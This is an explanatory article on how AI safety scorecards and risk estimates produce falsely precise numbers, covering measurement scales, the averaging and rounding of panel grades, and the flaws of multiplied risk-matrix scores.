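# Spurious precision in scorecards and probability estimates for AI risk

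## What is being scored, and what makes a number falsely precise?

Several organisations rate AI companies on how well they manage the dangers of their own products, and many researchers and executives estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The ratings usually appear in a scorecard, a published table that rates several companies or systems on stated criteria, often with one total for each. A widely reported example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where an A counts as 4 and an F as 0.

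Seven outside experts read a file of evidence on each company and assigned letter grades. The institute converted the letters to numbers and averaged them, which gave Anthropic a 2.66. The hundredths came from the averaging, not from any reviewer's grade. Most figures in this field are produced in a similar way. Someone makes an ordered judgement, such as "weak", "C+" or "unlikely", and someone (often the same person) turns it into a number. The number may well be useful, but it tends to look more exact than the judgement it came from.

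Scorecards for AI companies are recent. A university team published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in AI risk management, issued its first ratings a year later, on a scale from 0 to 5. Siméon Campos of SaferAI told TIME that the ratings would "fill a hole" while governments made no assessments of their own. The Future of Life Institute published its first index that November.

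### Four kinds of number

The simplest figures are ordered labels. Companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing severe risks from those models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" capability level for a model that could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level for one that could open new routes. Some labels look like quantities. RAND, a research organisation, numbers its security levels from 1 to 5, but the 4 only means "stricter than 3". Level 4 is among the measures that Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

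Companies assign these labels mainly to decide what safeguards a model needs, but regulators have started to rely on the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Union's Code of Practice, whose signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. It also cites a California law, SB 53, which fines companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

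Panel grades come from invited experts. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked reviewers to grade nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute wants the results to put reputational pressure on companies and help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty commitments. Journalists also use the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported which companies had moved up or down the ranking and which had failed, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the scores to two decimal places.

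Percentage indices score a subject on many small criteria, then weight and combine the scores into one number, called a composite index. For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. They wrote for regulators, investors and campaigners. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average was 40.69; IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Zach Stein-Perlman alone runs the third index, AI Lab Watch (2025), which in July 2025 gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. A year later, it had not been updated since September 2025.

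The remaining kind of number is a probability, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. Researchers, forecasters and executives give such figures in surveys, interviews and policy debates, but they don't all mean the same thing by doom.

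### What the numerals mean

How much information a numeral carries depends on the rule for assigning it. In the standard account, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by how freely the numerals can be changed without losing information.

On an ordinal scale, only the order counts. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where talc is 1 and diamond is 10. Talc could be 3 and diamond 500 and the scale would work equally well, provided everything in between stayed in order. An interval scale has equal steps, so averages and differences are meaningful, but its zero is a convention. In Celsius, the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, as converting them to 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit shows. A ratio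 scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

Stevens defined each type of scale by the changes it allows. A ratio scale allows multiplying every value by a constant (x′ = ax), an interval scale also allows adding a constant (x′ = ax + b), and an ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. Hand's *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates his rule that one should use only statistics that still hold after every allowed change. The median meets this rule on an ordinal scale because the middle item stays in the middle under any renumbering that keeps the order. The mean does not, because stretching one part of the scale can move the mean past other items.

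Stevens conceded that psychologists routinely break his rule by averaging ordinal scores and often learn something by it, and he asked mainly for caution in the conclusions. Some statisticians reject his scheme altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who still apply it neglect both the old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Scale types are therefore more useful for testing whether a conclusion would change if the scorer had picked different numerals for the same labels than as a list of forbidden calculations.

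"High" and "Critical" are ordinal ratings. Letter grades are ordinal too, although the American grade-point system treats them as roughly interval. The Transparency Index is based on a count of disclosures, and Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale. A company with 40 disclosures has therefore made twice as many as one with 20, though it is less clear that it is twice as transparent. Probability also has a true zero, so 20% is double 10%. Because the scale is sound, any problem with a p(doom) figure lies in the evidence behind it or in the definition of doom.

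### Precision and its neighbours

People often use "precision", "accuracy", "reliability" and "validity" loosely, but a bathroom scale can illustrate the differences. Suppose a man weighs exactly 70 kilograms. Precision is how finely the scale displays his weight, whether as 70, 70.3 or 70.31. Accuracy is how close the reading is to 70. Reliability is whether he gets the same reading when he steps off and on again. When the instrument is a human judge, the usual check is inter-rater reliability, which is how closely raters working separately agree on the score for the same item. Validity is whether the reading measures what the man thinks it measures.

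These properties come apart easily. A faulty scale that reads 74.62 every time is precise and perfectly reliable, and it is wrong. A sound one that reads 70 is less precise and much more use. If the man takes his weight as a measure of how fit he is, no repair to the scale will help him, because weight is not fitness. (Engineers often use "precision" to mean repeatability, which is closer to reliability.)

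Unlike a bathroom scale's reading, an AI scorecard's result, such as Anthropic's 2.66, can't be checked against a known true value. This makes accuracy largely impossible to assess, so the argument has to be about reliability and validity.

Spurious precision means stating a figure more precisely than the evidence and method behind it support. It arises in AI ratings in three ways.

Some scores are reported to more digits than the raters' error supports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31 and a C+ in December 2025, and seven months later a new edition gave it 2.28 and a C. Between the two editions the institute added two indicators and one panel member, either of which could account for a 0.03 shift even if OpenAI had done nothing. In the same table, Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, with 0.88 against 0.87. The institute keeps individual grades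 confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed or judge whether gaps of that size are meaningful. The Transparency Index average of 40.69 has the same problem on a smaller scale. It is a mean over thirteen companies, and a one-point change in one company's score would move it by about 0.08.

Scores can also become falsely precise through arithmetic that the scale does not support. Stelling and colleagues score a criterion at 25% when a framework addresses it "partially" and at 50% when it does so "moderately". From such scores they calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 51%, almost triple the median of 18%. That ratio depends on counting "moderately" as exactly twice "partially". Other numbers would fit the two words equally well and give a different ratio.

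A score can also measure something other than what its name suggests. SaferAI's percentages rate what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, citing xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at matters such as testing and research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21%. Both results can be right because they measure different things, but they cannot both be overall safety scores. The Future of Life Institute works mostly from public documents and admits that it is hard to distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little.

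Rounding removes excess digits, but it doesn't help when a number is taken to measure the wrong thing. IBM's score of 95 is a fairly exact measure of disclosure, and rounding it to "about 100" would not correct the mistake of someone who read it as a measure of how dangerous IBM's models are.

### The case for numbers

Prose has faults too, so these problems with numbers are not a reason to go back to it. SaferAI's study found safety thresholds that rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two executives can agree that a risk is acceptable when one means a one-in-a-thousand chance and the other means one in ten, a disagreement they would see if they both wrote down a figure.

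Numbers also make it easier to compare companies and follow them over time. Wan and colleagues report that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the next round, when Meta's score dropped by 29 points. They had rewritten the indicators and added new companies by then, so some of the drop in the average may come from those changes. Scoring also led companies to make new information public in the 2024 round, on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which an essay on openness probably would not have done.

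Readers can also check a number when its workings are published with it. Stelling and colleagues publish a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning for each of 780 pairings of company and criterion, so anyone who thinks a 25% should have been a 50% can find the passage and argue. They concede that reasonable evaluators might sometimes disagree with a score.

In May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a rebuilt AI Lab Watch in a short LessWrong post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He added that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why, in that case, there were so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that more conservative alternatives would fail to convey real information.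 He knew of no good way to de-emphasise the numbers without losing their value. habryka, who had worked on the site's design, defended them more modestly, writing that they sort a mass of text into categories and show readers where to look, usually where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low.

Anders Lindström liked the breakdown of each company's position but called it silly to give a score based on guesswork. When other readers marked his comment down, he asked them to explain what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, but nobody in the thread replied.

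The question was fair, though habryka's defence does not depend on an answer, since a rough sense of high and low is enough to guide a reader to the interesting parts. Anyone who wants to say that one company is ten points safer than another does need an answer. A 37 on the Transparency Index has a fairly clear meaning because it refers to a fixed list of disclosures. SaferAI describes in writing what 25% means on each criterion, but a company can reach an overall 25% in many ways, and no description covers them all. In AI Lab Watch's July 2025 table, 37% was OpenAI's score for boosting safety research, a category to which Stein-Perlman had given 14% of the total weight. Readers had to click on the cell and read what he had written there to find out what the score meant.

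## How does a panel's judgement become a grade such as 2.66?

The Future of Life Institute describes its method in enough detail for a reader to trace most of the steps from the raw evidence to Anthropic's 2.66. In April 2026 its staff emailed the nine companies a 35-question survey about matters they seldom disclose, such as how they treat whistleblowers and what ties they have to the outsiders who test their models. Five answered. Staff also gathered public material up to 3 June, including technical reports, news coverage and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour. The institute cannot check what companies report about themselves and assumes it is true, which it calls a significant limitation.

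Staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets for six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. For each of the 37 indicators, the sheets list what it covers, why it matters and what is known about each company. They also summarise relevant laws, including Chinese ones, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary pledges and reviewers may know less about the rules that bind those companies. The institute provides the laws as context, and reviewers decide how much weight to give them.

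Each reviewer reads the sheets for the domains closest to his or her expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain, without scoring the individual indicators. The reviewer decides how much each indicator counts towards the letter. The institute calls the sheets' grading scales absolute, meaning that a company earns its grade by meeting a standard and not by beating its rivals. Anthropic could have received 42 letters from the seven reviewers, but it received fewer because not every reviewer graded every domain.

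The institute lets experts choose their own weights so that they can stress what they consider most critical. Reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which a checklist of policy clauses could easily miss. This freedom also produces odd results. The July 2026 edition has a new indicator on military use of AI, and most of the nine companies now seek defence work, yet reviewers explicitly counted the matter against only Anthropic. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, but both received a D- for safety frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The institute concedes that letting experts choose their own weights is in tension with keeping grades consistent across the panel.

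### From letters to decimals

The institute converts each letter with the American grade-point system, in which an A+ is 4.3, an A is 4.0, an A- is 3.7, a B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores:

domain score = sum of the reviewers' grades ÷ number of reviewers who graded the domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

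Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, even though existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten.

Suppose five reviewers grade a company's governance B, B, B-, B- and C+. Their grades convert to 3.0, 3.0, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.3, which average 2.74. If the last reviewer had chosen a C instead, the average would be 2.68, and the company's overall score would fall by a sixth of the difference, or 0.01. So in a panel of about this size, one reviewer changing one grade by one step shifts the second decimal of the overall score by about one.

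This makes it fairly easy to see which gaps matter. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69. To close that gap, the reviewers would have had to raise every grade they gave Meta by about two steps, so a slightly different mood on the day would not have reversed the order. By contrast, OpenAI's fall from 2.31 to 2.28 amounts to a total of only about three steps across some thirty grades.

The change of panel could explain the fall in OpenAI's total. The December panel had eight members, and by July two had left and one had joined. If a new reviewer marked OpenAI a full letter lower than the rest in one domain that five people graded, that alone would take 0.03 off its total. The two new indicators are a less likely cause, since both belong to current harms, where OpenAI's grade rose from C- to C. OpenAI also gained a step in existential safety. Its grade fell in risk assessment (B to C+), governance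 (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-).

OpenAI may really have got slightly worse. Reviewers criticised its shifting position on state AI laws and its leadership's power to override its safety advisers.

### Which way to round

The institute prints a C beside OpenAI's 2.28, with a downward arrow because OpenAI had a C+ in December. Its account of the grading ends with the averages and gives no rule for turning them back into letters, but a note under the scorecard describes 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and the rest as "grade boundaries". If 2.3 is the boundary for a C+, then 2.28 falls just short and earns a C. That would mean the institute rounds down, which fits every overall letter in both editions, though the results text of the July edition lists OpenAI as "C+, 2.28" directly above a table that gives it a C.

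The institute seems to round the domain letters down as well. Meta has three D+ grades, a D-, a C- and an F. If each letter were the one nearest to the underlying average, Meta's overall score could be at most 1.26, but it is 1.32. Mistral has a D- in information sharing and an F in the other five domains. If every reviewer had failed it in those five, its overall score would be below 0.17. Its score is 0.33, so some reviewers must have given it passing grades in domains where the published letter is an F.

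The table below compares the July results with two recalculations. One averages the six published domain letters, and the other replaces the overall letter with the one closest in value to the score.

| Company | Average of published domain letters | Published score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
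| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest letter grade would raise the grades of six of the nine companies and change some of the institute's main findings. The institute reports that no company scored above a C+ in either edition, a finding eWeek put in its headline, and takes this as a sign that even the strongest companies are far from adequate. With nearest rounding, Anthropic would have had a B- both times. OpenAI would have had a C+ both times, so its grade would not have fallen. The institute also reports three failing companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe, as evidence that poor safety is a global problem. Only Mistral, the European one, would still fail.

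Rounding down is defensible, and there is a case for requiring a company to reach a safety grade fully before it gets the credit. But the institute counts a reviewer's B- as exactly 2.7, the lowest average that still earns a B-, so one lower grade can take away a B- that every other reviewer gave. If six reviewers give a company a B- and the seventh gives it a C+, the average is 2.64 and the published letter is a C+. A single higher grade would not raise the letter unless it was far out of line with the rest.

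The letter grades here are more misleading than the scores they are rounded from, although rounding is the usual remedy for too many digits. A reader who sees OpenAI's score go from 2.31 to 2.28 will guess that little changed, but one who sees its grade go from C+ to C, with an arrow pointing down, will guess that the company slipped. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 over the same period and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, but neither has an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary.

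### Fifth and sixth place

The published letters leave out information that affects the ranking. Z.ai ranks fifth, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in sixth, but the letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud higher. The two companies' letters match in five domains, and in the remaining one, governance and accountability, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. The institute repeats the governance grades in a separate table with the companies in the same order, so a misaligned table doesn't explain the discrepancy.

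The ranking doesn't require an arithmetical mistake either. A governance average of 0.70 earns a D- and an average of 0.69 earns an F, so the gap may be tiny, and Z.ai could have offset it with slightly higher averages behind the identical letters elsewhere. The reviewers' comments do little to clarify the ranking. They cite retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba Cloud, and some note that Z.ai had no reported incidents of that kind, yet Alibaba Cloud has the better governance grade. Fifth place therefore depends on domain averages that the institute does not publish, and one reviewer could have reversed it by changing one grade.

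The institute says OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that category in the published table. The claim is presumably based on the same unprinted averages.

### Sixty-five small judgements

SaferAI, by contrast, calculates its percentages by making many narrow judgements about a single document and combining them with fixed weights. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but its own panel does the grading.

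Stelling and colleagues score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because they think it takes more precision to distinguish silence from a bare mention than to distinguish two middling answers. Firm language such as "we will" scores higher than loose language such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment), and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores. The team weighted the criteria by how important it thought they were for managing risk, and gave the four dimensions equal weight.

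Anthropic's score for risk identification shows how the weights work. Classifying known risks counts for 40% of the dimension, looking for unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could lead to harm) for 40%. Anthropic scored 37.5%, 0% and 28.5% on these, which combine to 26.4%, published as 26%. It scored 21%, 41% and 49% on the other three dimensions, and the average of the four scores, 34.25%, is published as 34%. OpenAI's average of 33.25% is published as 33%.

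A single judgement could close the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Under risk modelling, Stelling and colleagues ask whether a company has published risk models for every type of risk it has identified. This criterion counts for 40% of risk modelling, and so for 16% of the dimension and 4% of the total. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 25% on it, which is the "partially" level. If the scorers had given OpenAI "moderately" (50%), as they did Meta and xAI, its total would have risen by one point to 34.25%, level with Anthropic. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between these two levels is not always sharp. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere, at 26 points, is too large for such judgements to close.

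The paper's own tables differ by a similar margin. In the main results, OpenAI leads on risk analysis and evaluation with 28%, just ahead of Meta with 27%. In the detailed table in the appendix, Meta leads with 30% and OpenAI has 25%. Each company's score changes by three points between the tables, more than the one point between them in the main results. Five companies, including Anthropic, also have totals one point higher in the appendix. Stelling and colleagues rescored criteria when companies revised their frameworks, so one of the tables may be left over from an earlier round.

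An error in the same table probably explains why the "peer ceiling", the score for matching the best of one's peers on every criterion, is 51% in one version of the paper and 54% in a later one. The later version's appendix has 52%. That appendix gives a ceiling of 30% for risk analysis and evaluation, which is Meta's score for the dimension. Taking the best score on each criterion, as the definition requires, gives 39%. The four ceilings average 53.75% with the 39% figure and 51.5% with the 30% figure, which could appear as either 51% or 52%.

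Anthropic's score of 34% measures its commitments against criteria that Stelling and colleagues took from the practices of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It does not mean that Anthropic manages a third of its risks. They describe the criteria as an aspirational benchmark that the young AI industry was bound to fall short of. They check whether a company has made a commitment, but do not judge the commitment's quality. A company could score well by defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, or by promising outside audits and then picking a weak auditor. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

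The 34% applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one that dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute.

SaferAI published every score and weight, so readers can find its small inconsistencies, but they would not be able to find errors of the same size in the Future of Life Institute's averages.

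## What goes wrong when ordered labels are treated as quantities?

The grade-point system gives an A four points and a B three, but any other numbers that kept the letters in order would fit a reviewer's grades equally well. The choice of numbers sometimes decides who comes first. For example, a reviewer might grade two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, on the same five criteria. Alder gets one B and four Cs, and Birch gets two As, two Ds and an F. Alder leads 11 to 10 on the usual scale, but Birch leads 12 to 11 if an A is worth five points and the other grades keep their values.

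With the usual points, Alder averages 2.2 and Birch 2.0. A second analyst might give an A six points, because the reviewer awards an A only when outside auditors have confirmed the company's work, which makes it much harder to get than a B. Alder would still average 2.2, but Birch would average 2.8.

| Coding | F | D | C | B | A | Alder's mean | Birch's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
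| Harder A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The reviewer's opinion is the same in both rows, and the letters give no reason to prefer either row. A third analyst could argue that the difference between doing nothing (F) and doing something (D) matters most for safety, and widen that gap instead, which would increase Alder's lead.

### When the order of two means is safe

A mean can be built up one step at a time. Every criterion with a D or better earns the company the step from F to D, every criterion with a C or better also earns the step from D to C, and so on. If F counts as zero, then:

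mean = sum over all steps of (size of the step × share of grades that reach it)

The shares for the two companies are:

| Share of grades at or above | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Birch | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Alder leads in the first two columns and Birch in the last two, so larger steps at the bottom help Alder and larger steps at the top help Birch. If Alder had led or tied in every column, no recoding that kept the order could have put Birch ahead, because each step, whatever its size, would have added at least as much to Alder's mean as to Birch's. Statisticians call leading or tying in every column first-order stochastic dominance. When neither company dominates, the means can always be reversed by making a step where the trailing company leads large enough.

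Some real comparisons come out the same whatever numbers replace the letters, as long as better letters get higher numbers. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta's domain grades, sorted from best to worst, are each at least as high as Mistral's, which are a D- and five Fs. Meta therefore stays ahead under any such numbers.

### Labels that cover a range

Alder's four Cs counted as identical, but in practice a C covers everything from barely better than a D to nearly a B. Two economists studied this complication in surveys that ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, give an example with two groups:

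| Group | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Group A's answers on the three-label scale stochastically dominate group B's, and when the labels are coded 0, 1 and 2, group A averages 0.65 and group B averages 0.60. Bond and Lang then treat happiness as continuous and assume that it follows a bell curve in each group. They also assume that everyone switches labels at the same two points, which they set at 0 and 1. The fitted curves have means of -0.18 for group A and -0.14 for group B, so group B is now happier on average.

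The reversal comes from the difference in spread. Group A has more people at the top and fewer in the middle, which fits a wider curve. In both groups more than half the people lie below 0, so a wider curve needs a lower centre to keep the same share of people below 0.

The published version of the paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019), examines nine prominent areas of happiness research and reports that plausible transformations reverse the standard results. In the earlier draft, Bond and Lang (2016) stress that the argument is purely statistical and would hold for any continuous quantity that people report in a few ordered categories. They mention restaurant cleanliness grades, which are similar to safety grades.

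Their conclusion, that it is almost never possible to rank two groups' mean happiness without further assumptions, is strong partly because they treat every recoding as equally good, including some that make one step enormously larger than another. It also applies to large samples, where a researcher can estimate the spread of each group. A panel of seven reviewers is too small for that, so for AI scorecards, simply checking which company leads at each step is more useful than fitting curves.

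### Multiplying labels

Many organisations multiply ordered labels, which requires stronger assumptions than averaging them. They usually do this with a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by a likelihood label and a severity label. Risk matrices are especially popular when there is little or no data, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021).

A typical example comes from the Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports Northern Ireland's health service. Staff score likelihood from 1 ("rare") to 5 ("almost certain") and consequence from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), then multiply the two. A rare catastrophe and an almost certain but negligible event both score 5, and both are graded "moderate". The 25 combinations yield only 14 different scores, which the guidance sorts into four grades.

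The multiplication treats "almost certain" as five times as likely as "rare". Real likelihoods vary far more than that. Suppose that each step up either scale means a tenfold increase, so that likelihood runs from one in 10,000 to near certainty and harm from 1 unit to 10,000. The three risks below then have the same expected harm, which is likelihood times harm:

| Risk | Expected harm | Matrix score | Grade |
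|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and catastrophic | 1/10,000 × 10,000 = 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Moderate |
| Unlikely and major | 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 | 2 × 4 = 8 | High |
| Possible and moderate | 1/100 × 100 = 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | High |

Multiplying the scores gives the catastrophe the lowest grade, although its expected harm is no smaller than that of the other two risks. When labels stand for powers of ten, the correct operation is addition, which would give all three a 6. Multiplication understates risks in the low-likelihood, high-severity corner of the grid, where people would place most AI catastrophes.

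Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. When severe hazards tend to be rare and frequent ones mild, its rankings can be worse than chance.

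Cox demonstrated this with the simplest possible matrix, which has two levels of frequency and two of severity. Low frequency with low severity is a low risk, high with high is a high risk, and the two mixed cells are medium. He then supposed that frequency falls steadily as severity rises, so that frequency = z − severity for some constant z. Put z at 0.75 and the line between low and high at 0.5 on both scales, and four hazards might look like this:

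| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

On this line, every risk rated low is greater than 0.125 and every risk rated medium is smaller. A manager who dealt with medium risks before low ones would therefore get every such pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. A matrix can also misrank two hazards when likelihood and severity are unrelated, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) shows in its explanation of Cox's proof, but misranking is more likely when they are negatively related.

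More serious hazards are often rarer, because people work hardest to prevent them. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) makes this point and tests Cox's argument on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The paper takes the frequencies from Canadian public health reports for 1987 to 1996 and assigns each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity had a correlation of -0.81.

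The matrix showed clear range compression, with risks in the "low" category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. The ranking errors didn't appear in the real data, where the infections rated medium carried more risk than those rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues got an error only after they fitted a curve to the data and generated four more hazards from it. The matrix rated two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium, but it rated a real virus with a fitted risk of 10 as low. They concluded that Cox was right in principle but that the problem had limited practical scope in their case.

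Miscoloured cells may be a more common danger in risk matrices. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, a review of 30 papers that recommend these matrices found red cells that carried less risk than yellow ones.

### A hazard score from 1 to 64

AI companies have taken up multiplied scores too. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, scores each hazard:

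risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 ("very low probability") to 4 ("high probability"). The other four factors each take the value 0.5, 1 or 2. The lowest possible score is therefore 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot often drifts into an unhelpful tone until someone restarts it, and a software agent very rarely destroys a hospital's only copy of its records in an instant. Staff notice either problem easily, and neither spreads.

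| Factor | Chatbot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability: 4 | Very low probability: 1 |
| Duration | Transient: 0.5 | Permanent: 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual: 0.5 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable: 0.5 | Easily detectable: 0.5 |
| Predictability | Localised: 0.5 | Localised: 0.5 |
| Score | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 |

The chatbot and the agent tie only because of the numbers assigned to the labels. NVIDIA attaches no probabilities to its four frequency labels, so they could just as well count as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the chatbot would then score 1,000 to the agent's 4. If instead the frequency numbers stayed the same and "permanent" and "instantaneous" counted as 20 each, the agent would score 40 and the chatbot would still score 4.

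The formula has no term for how many people a hazard harms or how badly. An accident that instantly deletes a holiday photograph and one that instantly kills someone both get the maximum for severity, because both are permanent and instantaneous. The sample entry in NVIDIA's template also gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which the published values can't produce because no possible score falls between 48 and 64.

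Simkin and colleagues write that the exact quantity of each risk "does not provide much insight", since people perceive risk differently, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more valuable. But those relative levels change when the codes assigned to the labels change. A score would also be easier to interpret if the company stated a limit on the likelihood and size of the harm it will accept, but all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues rated scored below 25% on setting such a limit.

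NVIDIA uses a sounder method to decide how much oversight a model needs. Before the detailed scoring, staff rate the model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's category. A simple object detector rates 1 on capabilities, but its category becomes 3 when it is used in a transport product. A model in category 5 needs approval from an independent committee, and a model in category 4 needs approval from a business unit leader. Taking the highest rating requires only that a 4 on one criterion be comparable with a 4 on another, so staff don't have to decide how much worse a 4 is than a 3.

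### Adding layers, or keeping the order

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) argue in *CORTEX* that the EU's AI Act sorts applications into broad categories that allow no finer distinctions. Without numbers, they say, an overseer can't tell whether a chatbot that makes things up is more dangerous than a recommendation system whose performance drifts. They used more than 1,200 recorded incidents to draw up 29 groups of technical weaknesses, and they score each group in several stages.

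One scoring method multiplies likelihood by impact and applies an exponential function that makes the score risk-averse. It then adjusts the score for context, governance, technical exposure, the place of deployment and the risk that remains after safeguards. Finally, it combines the results statistically and runs Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how much the result can vary.

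Fixed scores don't show the possibility of rare, very bad outcomes. The simulations address this, but they can't correct how labels are turned into numbers. If a simulation varies the likelihood and impact ratings but keeps the same numbers for the labels, it can produce a narrow range around a score that would have been different with another reasonable set of numbers. The adjustments add to the problem because someone has to choose a size and weight for each.

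Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary or inconsistent, so they ask only for an order of severity. From that order they calculate an index called AIH, which describes how a type of harm is spread across the severity levels. It is a variation on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. On annotated incidents from a public database, political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention. The ranking of harm types held when they tried different severity orderings and added noise to the annotations.

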